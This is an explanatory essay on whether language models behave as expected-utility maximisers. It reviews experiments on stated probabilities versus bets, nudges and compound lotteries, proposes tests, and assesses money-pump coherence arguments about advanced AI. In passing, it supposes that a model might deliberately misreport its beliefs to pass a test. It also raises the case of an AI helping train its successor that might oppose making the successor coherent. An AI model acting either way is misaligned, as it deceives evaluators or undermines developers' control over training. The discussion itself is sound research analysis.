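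Some evidence suggests that a model's answers to questions don't carry over well to its actions. *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* describes a benchmark that pairs questions about a model's opinions and values with questions about how it would act, and the two sets of answers often disagree. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models in repeated games could revise their beliefs about an opponent roughly as probability theory requires, but did so less well as the game went on.

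### The contract experiment

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families a series of nine contracts to write Python functions. A correct submission earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it had to write the code and was then told whether the code had passed. Every result and the running total stayed in the prompt for the remaining contracts.

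The researchers used some tasks that all the models could solve and some that none could. They built 512 series, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. They switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task before stating its chance of success.

All the models stayed overconfident, even after failing half of the tasks they had accepted, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective. By the fifth contract it accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made about zero profit.

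To find out whether these decisions fit expected utility, Barkan and colleagues grouped them by the model's wealth w at the time. For each level of wealth, they found the threshold p(w) that best separated the stated chances of accepted contracts from those of declined ones. The thresholds correctly classified nearly all of every model's decisions. An expected-utility maximiser is indifferent at its threshold, so:

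p(w)·u(w + 1) + (1 − p(w))·u(w − 1) = u(w)

Applying this formula at successive levels of wealth gives the whole utility function. If the threshold is 70%, the dollar the model might lose matters 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as much as the dollar it might gain. All the models were risk-averse at every level of wealth. For most, risk aversion was roughly constant from −$2 upwards and lower below that.

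Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated chances. They required the fitted utility function to rise with wealth, but this check cannot fail, because for any threshold between 0 and 100% the formula gives the utility steps up to w and up from w the same sign. The average accuracy of the thresholds is also less impressive than it looks, because it gives every level of wealth equal weight. Only two of the 512 series allow a model to reach $8 before its last contract, and a threshold is almost certain to fit two decisions.

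The chooser from the Allais section that discounts uncertain chances by 10% would also follow a threshold perfectly, although it violates independence. It accepts when 0.9p is above one half, or when p is above about 55.6%. Under the formula, it would count as a mildly risk-averse expected-utility maximiser.

Changing the stakes would distinguish the two. If the threshold for $1 contracts is 55.6% at every level of wealth, the fitted utility function implies a threshold of 61% for contracts that pay or cost $2, while the chooser that discounts its chances would still use 55.6%.

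The inferred risk aversion may not come from the models' attitude to money. The prompt included instructions to maximise profit, but also to decline contracts they weren't confident about and to be more careful after a failure. A model that follows these warnings declines some contracts with a positive expected profit. It may also treat its stated chances as too high and act on lower ones. A tester who wants to measure risk aversion should remove the warnings.

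An agent's confidence can also change during a long task. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for their chance of success after every step of a software repair task, with up to 70 tool calls per task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. An agent may therefore base a later choice on a different probability from the one it gave at the start.

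### Comparing stated probabilities with actions

In the contract experiment, each model wrote its chance of success just before its decision, so it may have made the decision fit the number. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked for the probability and the decision in separate sessions. They tested GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Given a patient's details, the model either stated the probability of a condition or chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The four sets of cases covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children.

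The main test needs no assumption about the model's utility function. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about a patient, the model's action should not improve on that probability in predicting whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model assigns each of 100 patients a 40% chance of heart disease, but the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than those it doesn't. Its diagnoses must then depend on information that the 40% leaves out.

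All 16 combinations of model and condition failed this test, though the failures were small for the stronger models. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others. To pass a second test, a model had to shift towards actions that suit a sick patient as its stated probability of sickness rose. Nine of the 16 clearly passed, and only one, Llama on fever, clearly failed.

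Failing the main test doesn't prove that a model has two different beliefs. If the model rounds 37% and 43% to 40%, or its estimate varies between sessions, the action adds information because it is a second measurement of the same belief. Passing also proves little, as Yamin and colleagues point out, because a model that deliberately misreports its beliefs could pass.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, found much larger gaps between models' stated probabilities and their bets. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probability of events from the forecasting site Metaculus, then gave each model $100 and a market price and asked it to bet. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet on it at a market probability of 45% and against it at 75%. Each model bet on the side favoured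 by its stated probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time.

When the event was a fair coin toss, every model except Gemma 2 9B chose the right side of the bet every time, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also staked exactly the right amount. The models were also fairly consistent across the two goals they were given. The sides they chose when told to maximise expected money correlated at 85% to 90% with those they chose when told to use a logarithmic utility function.

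The prompt may explain part of this pattern. The published example of a Metaculus question includes a sample bet on "Yes" but none on "No", while the coin-toss prompt has one of each. A model that copied the sample would bet on "Yes" under both utility functions, whatever probability it had stated. A tester should include sample bets on both answers or on neither.

Newer models do better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, for 16 responses to each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Three of the responses were probability judgements and 13 were decisions. Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, a model should act whenever the probability is above one third if:

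- the prompt sets a threshold of 33.3%
- missing the event costs twice as much as a false alarm
- acting is a bet that wins two points if the event occurs and loses one if it doesn't

Smolin and Wilder assumed that, in each case, all 16 responses depended on one hidden number, the model's degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the problem was a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest model.

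These were all one-off decisions, with no balance carried from one to the next. The models also had to adopt the stated payoffs, which they don't always do. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models tend to default to their own preferences instead of the user's.

### What the gaps mean for probabilistic sophistication

Probabilistic sophistication requires one probability measure to fit all of a model's bets, but it doesn't require the model to report that measure correctly. Suppose a model reports a 60% chance for an event but always bets on it as if the chance were 40%. Its bets fit a single measure if it also bets against the event as if that chance were 60%, but not if it uses 40% for both sides, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

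None of these studies can detect the second case, in which a model avoids uncertain bets on both sides of an event. Pal and colleagues did not offer bets on each side separately, and Smolin and Wilder's matched decisions all concern the same side of each event, so such a model could look coherent in either study.

A tester can check both sides by using the agent's own work as the unknown urn. The agent first submits its code. Before the tests run, the tester makes two copies of the session and offers one bet in each:

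- $101 if the code passes, or $100 with a known chance of 50%
- $101 if the code fails, or $100 with a known chance of 50%

As in the urn test with the $1 bonus, a probabilistically sophisticated agent takes the bet on its code in at least one copy. The bets come after the submission so that the agent can't win by failing deliberately. The tester should repeat this many times and score the answers as in the urn test.

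### Stated probabilities that break the rules

In many cases, the stated probabilities could not all come from one measure anyway. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and for any two events A and B:

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4's judgements broke both rules in a consistent direction, much as people's do. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) gives examples of models that also break the simpler rule that making an event more specific cannot make it more likely.

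According to *Beyond Calibration* (2026), anyone who breaks the rules of probability is open to a sure loss. Suppose an agent gives a job a 60% chance of succeeding and a 50% chance of failing. If it pays $60 for a bet that returns $100 on success and $50 for a bet that returns $100 on failure, it spends $110 and gets back $100 whatever happens. But the loss occurs only if the agent acts on the probabilities it states.

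A model's internal representations may also contain more coherent information than its answers. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) extracted probabilities from the internal representations of open models. These were more coherent than the models' stated probabilities, partly because the method requires the probabilities of an event and its complement to add up to 1. The extracted probabilities were also close to the true ones.

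*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found frequent violations of coherence when it collected a model's probabilities in separate conversations, but stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation, where they could see their earlier answers. An agent that keeps its history may therefore look more coherent than the same model in a questionnaire, because it can adjust each answer to fit the earlier ones.

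The most recent evidence concerns the law of total probability, a rule that closely resembles the reduction of compound lotteries. It gives an event's chance by adding up its chances under each possible background condition, weighted by how likely each condition is. For example, if a source has a 70% chance of being careful, and a claim has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 40% if not, the claim's overall chance of being true is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for each of these probabilities in separate sessions, then compared each model's direct answer for the overall chance with the one calculated from its other answers.

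The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so noise does not explain them. All the models were almost perfectly coherent on made-up problems that stated every probability. Most of the incoherence occurred when the prompt used words such as "usually" or the claim had several linked parts. On problems with both features, the average gaps for Gemini and Haiku were equivalent to about 15 and 19 percentage points near even odds.

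A model that reduces compound lotteries with stated chances may therefore fail when it has to estimate the chance of each stage, as agents usually must. Potash's test involved no choices, so it does not show whether such a model would also pay the wrong amount for a two-stage bet.

### Nudges and stable choice

An agent's choices can also depend on how its environment presents the options. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) had 14 models play a game from an earlier study with human players. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. The prize values start hidden, and the player can spend points to reveal them one at a time. The models called tools to reveal a value or select a basket.

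In some rounds, the game offered a default basket at the start. People chose that basket 88% of the time when it was offered as the default and 51% of the time when it wasn't. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini accepted the default every time. In other rounds, the game suggested a random basket. People took an early suggestion 35% of the time, and many models took it significantly more often. Stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not differ significantly from people in either case.

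Following a nudge can be consistent with expected utility. The default basket was better than average, and accepting it saved the cost of looking. Each suggestion came with one free look at a high-value prize. But a model that accepts every default cannot be weighing what each one is worth. Cherep and colleagues also found that this problem may not show up in earnings. When defaults were offered, nearly all the models earned about as much as people did, including those that accepted automatically.

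More reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to follow defaults. It accepted 99% of them at its minimal reasoning setting and fewer than people did at medium, which cost about 100 times as much. A test result at one reasoning setting may not hold for the same agent at a cheaper setting.

In a lottery test, a preselected option or an extra confirmation screen could change the agent's choice. If only the two-stage lottery has the extra screen, the screen's effect may look like a failure to reduce the compound lottery.

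### A two-stage lottery as a job

Nobody appears to have published a test of reduction in which an agent earns and spends money over time. In the following version, an agent manages a simulated account and chooses between a fixed fee and a job that pays $100 if it succeeds. The job comes in three versions with the same overall chance:

| Version | Chance of client approval | Chance that the job runs successfully | Overall chance of payment |
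| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-stage | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| One-stage control | Already approved | 40% | 40% |
| Approval only | 40% | Certain | 40% |

The agent must commit before the client decides, because if it could wait for the approval and then switch to the fee, the two-stage job would be worth more than the control. A server runs the job, so the agent's skill and effort don't affect the outcome. All versions of the job and the fee involve the same number of tool calls and pay at the same time.

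1. Build a history. Let the agent complete ten jobs of each version, with fixed outcomes that match the stated chances. In the two-stage version, the client approves five jobs and four of them succeed. In the others, four of the ten jobs pay.
2. Make the money matter. Let the agent spend its balance on something useful at the end, such as extra test runs for a user's program.
3. Copy the session. Save the agent's state after the history, and offer one job against one fee in each copy. The memory and balance are then identical in every comparison.
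4. Vary the fee. Use amounts from $14 to $58 in steps of $4, with 20 copies for each amount and version, or 720 in total. List the job first in half of them, with neither option preselected. For each version, estimate the fee at which the agent takes the job half of the time.
5. Check the arithmetic. In separate copies, ask for the overall chance of payment. The correct answer is always 40%.

Copying the session also reduces noise. Smolin and Wilder had two models continue several times from the same written reasoning, and found that this shared reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities the models stated for a case.

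Reduction requires the same switching fee for all three versions. The table shows where four choosers would switch, ignoring their existing balance:

| Chooser | Two-stage | One-stage control | Approval only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected-value maximiser | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Expected-utility maximiser with u(x) = √x | $16 | $16 | $16 |
| 10% discount, working backward | $32.40 | $36 | $36 |
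| Thinks clients approve a fifth less often than stated | $32 | $40 | $32 |

The approval-only version separates the last two choosers. Both undervalue the two-stage job compared with the control, but only the one that distrusts clients also undervalues the approval-only job. That chooser may reduce compound lotteries perfectly but not believe the stated chance.

An agent can pass easily by multiplying 0.5 by 0.8. A harder version replaces the stated chances with records of past approvals and past runs, so the agent has to estimate the chance of success at each stage. The records should be long, because an agent with short records can value the two-stage job less than the control without violating reduction. For example, if an agent starts out thinking that every success rate is equally likely and then sees 20 records per stage that match the true rates, it estimates a 38.6% chance of success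 for the two-stage job and 40.9% for the control. With 200 records per stage, the estimates are 39.9% and 40.1%, a negligible difference.

In the hardest version of the test, the second stage depends on the agent's own code. The tester can't rely on the agent's stated chance of success, so the tester first finds the probability m at which the agent is indifferent between a bet with that known chance of winning and a bet on its code passing. The tester then offers a choice between a job that requires both working code and an approval that has a 50% chance, and a one-stage job with a chance of m/2. An agent that reduces compound lotteries and has a single probability for its own success is indifferent between the two jobs. If the agent prefers one even when the other pays a few dollars more, its results on the versions with stated chances help show whether the extra stage or the uncertainty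 about its code caused the preference.

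## What the violations imply for coherence arguments about advanced AI

Some AI researchers expect any sufficiently capable AI system to act as an expected-utility maximiser, even if nobody designs it to. Their coherence argument is that an agent that violates expected utility will accept trades that lose it money for no gain, and that a capable agent will avoid such trades. If the argument holds, the violations found in language models are faults that should disappear as the systems improve. Otherwise, even very capable systems could keep violating expected utility.

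### The argument in steps

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that self-improving AI systems will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions and to act roughly as rational economic agents. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gave a popular informal version. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They hold a slice of mushroom pizza and pay a penny to swap it for pineapple. They then swap that for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free, and end up with their original slice and a penny less. Yudkowsky claims more generally that an agent whose choices fit no utility function must be wasting something it values in a similar way.

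The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If an agent's choices do not fit expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a certain loss.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not accept such a series of trades.
3. Therefore, a sufficiently capable agent will choose as if it maximises expected utility.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines a version of this argument and adds the premise that knowing an AI system maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do. Without this premise, the conclusion could be true and still have no practical use.

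Yudkowsky's position is more cautious than the numbered version. He describes his examples as intuitive arguments rather than proofs, and accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he suggests that a system much more intelligent than people may look coherent to them because they can't spot its remaining inconsistencies.

### A money pump built from the common-ratio problem

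A money pump is a series of trades that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Yudkowsky built one from a version of the Allais problem with prizes of $1 million and $5 million, and it works equally well with Kahneman and Tversky's amounts. The pump works against an agent that prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000.

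1. The agent holds a ticket for a game with a first draw. The game ends with nothing 75% of the time, and otherwise the ticket pays $3,000.
2. Before the draw, an exploiter offers to change the prize to an 80% chance of $4,000 for a fee of $1. The agent's overall prospects would change from a 25% chance of $3,000 to a 20% chance of $4,000, so it pays.
3. The draw takes place. If the game ends, the agent has lost $1.
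4. If the game continues, the agent holds an 80% chance of $4,000. The exploiter offers to change the prize back to a sure $3,000 for another $1, and the agent pays again.

Whatever the draw, the agent does worse than if it had refused both offers. It either loses $1 instead of nothing or ends up with $2,998 instead of $3,000.

The fees can be much larger if the chooser that discounts uncertain chances by 10% works forward, multiplying the probabilities of the stages before it applies the discount. Before the draw, it values the original ticket at $675 and the changed one at $720, so it pays up to $45 for the first swap. If the game continues, it values the 80% gamble at $2,880 and pays up to $120 to swap back. The exploiter collects almost $45 in every round and almost $120 more in the quarter of rounds that continue, an average of about $75 per round on a ticket with an expected value of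 $750.

This pump works only on an agent that reduces compound lotteries, because the first swap is attractive only if the agent multiplies the probabilities of the two stages. If the same chooser works backward, it values the changed ticket at $648 and refuses the swap. Most people in the 1979 study took the safer option in the two-stage question, so the pump would not work on them, even though their one-stage choices violate independence. GPT-3 took the riskier option in that question, so the pump could have worked on it, even though its one-stage choices were consistent. Tests of whether a model is exploitable should therefore include the two-stage question.

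An agent that fails to reduce compound lotteries can lose money in a different way. The agent that works backward values a 20% chance of $4,000 at $720 if one draw decides it and at $648 if two draws do. It would therefore pay up to $72 to swap the two-stage ticket for a one-stage ticket, even if both paid out in the same circumstances. Whatever happens, it would end up with less money than if it had kept the original ticket. But an exploiter can charge for this swap only once, because the agent will not go back to the two-stage ticket for free. The agent also may not have lost anything by its own standards, since it may care how many draws there are.

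The pump also assumes that the agent chooses step by step. At the second offer, the agent compares a sure $3,000 with an 80% chance of $4,000 and ignores both its earlier plan and the 75% risk it has just survived.

### Foreseeing later choices

An agent that knows all the offers in advance can avoid this pump. It predicts that it would pay to swap back if the game continued, so it refuses the first swap, which would gain it nothing. Economists call this sophisticated choice.

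However, sophisticated choosers are vulnerable to a different pump. In Gustafsson (2022), *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book that defends the axioms of expected utility as requirements of rationality, the exploiter charges the agent to remove a later option. With the same amounts, it works like this:

1. The agent starts with the changed ticket, which gives it an 80% chance of $4,000 if the game continues.
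2. It knows that if the game continues, the exploiter will offer it a sure $3,000 in exchange for the gamble, at no charge.
3. It also knows that it would accept. Before the draw, this makes its overall prospects a 25% chance of $3,000, which it likes less than its current 20% chance of $4,000.
4. The exploiter offers to cancel the later offer for $1, and the agent pays.

The agent now has its original ticket and $1 less, though it could have kept the ticket for free by declining the later offer. The forward-working chooser with the 10% discount would still pay up to $45. Foresight therefore reduces the maximum loss from an average of $75 per round to $45.

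### Keeping to a plan

In 1990, the philosopher Edward McClennen defended another way to avoid money pumps, called resolute choice. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out, so it never pays for something it could have kept for free. In the original pump, it pays $1 for the first swap to get a 20% chance of $4,000, then refuses to swap back. In Gustafsson's version, it keeps its ticket, pays nothing and turns down the later offer.

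A resolute agent must turn down a sure $3,000 that it would take if it faced the same choice with no history. Peter Hammond's 1988 argument for expected utility rests on this conflict between plans and current preferences. As *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) reconstructs it, Hammond requires an agent to act on its preferences among the options still open at each point, and also to behave as it would if it settled on a course of action in advance. Given some technical assumptions, only an expected-utility maximiser can always do both. Resolute choosers don't always act on their current preferences, and sophisticated choosers don't always follow the plan they liked best at the start.

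Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that an agent's preferences after a draw need not match those of someone who never faced it. In his view, a risk is over once the agent has borne it, but it can still affect what the agent wants next. His best-known example is a mother who has one treat for two children and would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either child. When the coin favours her daughter, her son argues that she still prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, so she should toss again. She refuses because he has already had his chance.

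Gustafsson instead assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. The usual objection to resolute choice is that the agent must either act against its current preferences or change them. If it changes them, its success is not a defense of the preferences it had before.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues that the dispute depends on what the agent ultimately values. If the agent cares about risks for their own sake, paying to secure the risk it wants need not be irrational. If it cares only about final outcomes, paying to cancel an offer is wasteful, but then it has no need to act on a fresh comparison of the lotteries and can keep to its plan. In either case, the money pump does not show that rationality requires expected utility.

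The coherence argument is a prediction about AI systems, so it also matters whether developers could build a resolute agent. This seems feasible, since an agent can write its plan into memory and check each offer against it. Some researchers who study decision theory for AI design agents that choose a whole policy in advance, an approach called updateless decision theory. A defender of the coherence argument would have to explain why capable systems will adopt expected utility rather than this kind of commitment.

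### Maxmin choice and infra-Bayesianism

Gustafsson's book also has a money pump for agents with Ellsberg preferences. Take the three-colour urn again, with its 30 red balls and 60 yellow or black ones. The agent holds a ticket that depends on the toss of a fair coin:

- After heads, it pays $100 if the ball is red or black.
- After tails, it pays $100 if the ball is yellow.

This ticket has a 50% chance of winning whatever the colour of the ball, since red and black win on heads and yellow wins on tails. After the toss, the exploiter offers to swap the agent's bet for one with known odds. After heads, the agent can swap "red or black" for "yellow or black", and after tails it can swap yellow for red. If the agent always swaps, it still has a 50% chance of winning whatever the colour, because yellow and black now win on heads and red wins on tails.

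A risk-neutral maxmin agent that considers every mix possible will pay up to $33.33 for either swap, because swapping raises its worst-case chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3 after heads and from zero to 1/3 after tails. Suppose the exploiter charges $33 for a swap after the toss, or $32 before the toss to cancel the offers. The agent foresees that it will pay $33 to end up with the same 50% chance it already has, so it pays $32 to cancel the offers and keep a ticket it could have kept for free.

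Defenders of maxmin choice argue that someone who knows nothing about the mix of yellow and black has no basis for giving yellow an exact probability, and can reasonably judge a bet by its guaranteed chance of winning. One of the two ways they can respond to the pump is resolute choice, in which the agent refuses both swaps because it judged the whole original ticket before the toss.

The other is to choose the set of probability measures so that the agent's plan and its later choices agree. Sarin and Wakker (1998) found that, in a given decision tree, maxmin choosers can satisfy such consistency conditions, as expected-utility maximisers can. Rank-dependent choosers, who include those with a taste for certainty, can depart from expected utility in at most one stage. For maxmin, Epstein and Schneider (2003) proposed a condition called rectangularity. According to Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko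 (2022), it lets a modeller define the agent's preferences recursively, working back from the last stage.

In the coin example, rectangularity requires the agent to allow for one mix of balls after heads and a different mix after tails. The worst case for the original ticket is then no black balls after heads and no yellow balls after tails:

1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/6

The agent values the original ticket at $16.67 and the swapped ticket at $50, even before the toss. It now wants the swaps and has no reason to pay to cancel them, so the money pump fails. But it must act as if the coin toss could affect the contents of the urn. It also pays $33 to exchange one ticket with a 50% chance of winning for another with the same chance, which most people would consider a waste.

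Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning agents that applies a form of maxmin choice to AI. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it in 2020 because the world is too complex for an agent inside it to describe completely. An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its belief over hypotheses that each describe the whole world, and it may learn badly if none of them is true. An infra-Bayesian agent instead uses sets of measures, which can describe some features of the world and leave others open. It picks the policy with the best worst-case expected utility.

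The agent's rule for updating on observations also counts what its policy would have earned in branches that did not occur. After heads, it still counts the bet on yellow that it would have held after tails. The two bets together guarantee a 50% chance of winning, so it keeps its ticket. The theory makes resolute choice part of how the agent updates its beliefs. It shows that researchers can describe a learning agent precisely without giving it a single probability measure, but it does not show that training will produce such agents.

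### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley criticises the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023). He argues that none of the theorems often cited to show that violators are exploitable establishes this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems connect axioms to expected utility and do not mention exploitation. Dutch book arguments, which derive a sure loss from incoherent probabilities, place no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky calls the real argument, concerns policies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

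Commenters replied that the title was misleading because the theorems are real and relevant to coherence. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also proved a simple theorem. If an agent puts a price on every move between possible worlds, and no cycle of moves makes it pay to end up where it started, then its prices must satisfy a form of transitivity. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that its conclusion is much weaker than expected utility maximization.

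Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it is indifferent, adding $1 to the egg will make it choose the egg. If the extra dollar makes no difference, the agent has a preferential gap and its preferences are incomplete. Such an agent might swap the egg for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus $1. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up worse off.

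The agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It gave up the egg, so it will not accept the egg minus $1. Thornley proves that this policy never requires an agent with foresight and transitive strict preferences to choose against its preferences.

Gustafsson replied that this is a form of resolute choice. He argued that once the egg is gone, the agent has no reason to care that it could have kept it, and that it could avoid the pump equally well by completing its preferences. Thornley answered that the coherence argument concerns what capable agents will do, not what rationality requires, and that agents with good memories might well follow such a policy. I think Thornley is right, because the pump doesn't show that an agent must complete its preferences when a simple rule would also protect it.

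The same defence is weaker for agents that violate independence. In the common-ratio pump, the resolute agent must turn down a sure $3,000 that it strictly prefers, whereas Thornley's agent never has to act against a strict preference. Gustafsson does not assume completeness in his pump for a strict common-ratio reversal, although Thornley suggests that money pumps for the other axioms fail without it. Gustafsson needs completeness only for a stronger version of independence that also covers cases where the agent is indifferent in one of the two choices.

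Thornley's example suggests a way to look for incomplete preferences in a language model, which a single forced choice cannot reveal. The tester finds two very different options that the model picks about equally often, then adds gradually larger amounts of money to one of them. A noisy but indifferent model should pick the improved option more often as the amount grows, while a model with a preferential gap may not respond until the amount is large. The tester also needs a control with two similar options, to show that small amounts of added money can change the model's choices.

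### Any behaviour fits some utility function

According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, Shah also objected that expected utility rules out no behaviour if utility can depend on an agent's whole history. For any sequence of actions, some utility function ranks that sequence above every other, so even an agent that twitches at random could be maximising expected utility.

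AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes a traveller who pays an airline and ends up back at home. The airline could claim to have run a money pump, but the traveller valued the trip. Bales makes a similar point about someone who pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, but who may have wanted a different item at each moment.

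Gustafsson responds by counting two outcomes as different only if an agent could rationally prefer one to the other. This rules out many invented distinctions, but people may disagree about which preferences are rational. If regret at missing a sure $3,000 is rational, for instance, the usual Allais choices are consistent with independence.

Researchers who run these experiments on language models avoid this problem by assuming that only the stated prizes matter. The coherence argument needs a similar assumption about what advanced AI will value. Bales argues that this makes the argument less appealing, because it was supposed to predict an AI system's behaviour without detailed knowledge of the system. The need for this assumption also means that the argument does not establish that AI systems will pursue large, long-term goals. A system whose only goal is to answer the current question,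 or to follow its instructions exactly, can also maximise expected utility.

### Pressure towards coherence

Bales's other objections concern whether capable agents will avoid money pumps. Even well-optimised institutions can be exploitable. Company boards, for example, often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when every member's preferences are transitive. If three members rank X, Y and Z differently, the board may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards still use majority voting, presumably because its benefits outweigh its drawbacks or because few people can exploit the cycles.

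An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and be able to supply the goods it wants. Someone who can do both may have easier ways to take advantage of the agent, such as giving it false information, and satisfying the axioms does not protect against those. Full consistency also takes a lot of computation, and developers could put the same effort into improving the agent's knowledge of finance. An AI system that helps train its successor might even oppose making the successor's preferences consistent. If the system prefers C to A, it gains nothing from a successor that pays to get A instead of C.

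Bales also finds no strict money pump for continuity. The closest is Gustafsson's argument, which shows that an agent that violates continuity will pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in probability. The agent may get something for its money, so this is not a certain loss. In Bales's example, a system assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people and would pay any finite price to reduce the chance of that suffering. It is not obvious that training would remove such a preference.

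Bales concludes that exploitation will at most push advanced AI closer to maximizing expected utility, mainly in situations that it is likely to meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. Katja Grace defends a related claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021). She accepts that coherence does not logically entail goal-directed behaviour, but argues that there is still a pressure towards it. This pressure applies only to agents whose choices can frustrate their own preferences. For instance, an agent that already has goals may notice that its choices undermine them and correct itself.

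This weaker claim is much easier to defend than the numbered argument, but harder to test because it does not specify how strong the pressure is or how far it reaches.

### What the language model results support

In some results, models seem to move closer to expected utility. Reasoning models depend less on the order of the options than conversational models do, and the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested had almost no preference cycles. More reasoning also reduced the disagreement between models' choices and the prices they gave.

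These results are also what we would expect if training had simply taught models to calculate expected values. The two explanations make different predictions:

| Test | If models are becoming generally coherent | If models have learned to calculate expected values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allais pairs with dollar prizes | Few violations | Few violations |
| Allais pairs with prizes that have no number attached | Violations become rarer as models improve | Little or no improvement |
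| Ellsberg bets with a $1 bonus | Choices fit one probability measure, or one consistent alternative | No clear prediction, because the prompt leaves out a probability |
| Choices against prices, when expected values are equal | The two agree | They may disagree, because expected value does not settle the choice |
| Trades that undo earlier trades | The model refuses to pay twice | It refuses if it can put a value on each option |

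The evidence so far fits the calculation explanation somewhat better. Ge and colleagues traced the difference between reasoning and conversational models mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. Qwen3-4B followed expected value in simple gambles but still avoided unknown odds. Extra reasoning left most of the systematic gap between choices and prices in place. Among older models, Bini and colleagues found that the more capable ones showed more human-like violations of expected utility.

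Always calculating expected values still protects a model from the common-ratio pump, because the model then prefers the gamble on $4,000 both before and after the draw. Training agents to trade will probably remove other costly inconsistencies in their trading. This fits the claim that agents face pressure towards coherence where incoherence leads to losses. But we can infer little from this about whether the same agents will have consistent preferences over outcomes that nobody prices, such as their own autonomy or the welfare of different users.

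### One exploitable agent or many sessions

Most tests present each question in a new session, but a money pump requires the same agent to make both trades and bear both losses. If a model takes the risky option in one session and the safe option in another, it has lost nothing in either session.

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to the assumption that an agent's choice should not depend on options it can no longer reach. A human or an agent with a long history can remember its plan and refuse to reverse a trade. A language model in a new session can't do this unless someone puts the plan in its prompt. Separate sessions therefore fit the assumption of no memory unusually well, but they don't share a balance that the pump could drain.

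A company can supply that balance by letting thousands of sessions spend from one account. The company then bears the loss, even if each session chooses consistently. Random choice alone can cause such a loss. The noisy expected-utility maximiser described earlier picks the safer option in 88% of certainty questions and 62% of long-odds questions. If a new session handles each offer in the common-ratio pump, and a $1 fee does not change these rates, the model pays for the first swap in 38% of rounds. The game then continues a quarter of the time, and a new session pays to swap back in 88% of those cases. The company loses an average of about 46 cents per round in fees, although the model has a stable utility function and usually follows it.

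The company could prevent the second payment with a rule blocking any trade that reverses an earlier one at a cost. This would make the system as a whole harder to exploit without changing the model's preferences. So a violation across sessions does not show that a deployed system is exploitable, and a system can avoid exploitation even if the model inside it does not maximise expected utility.

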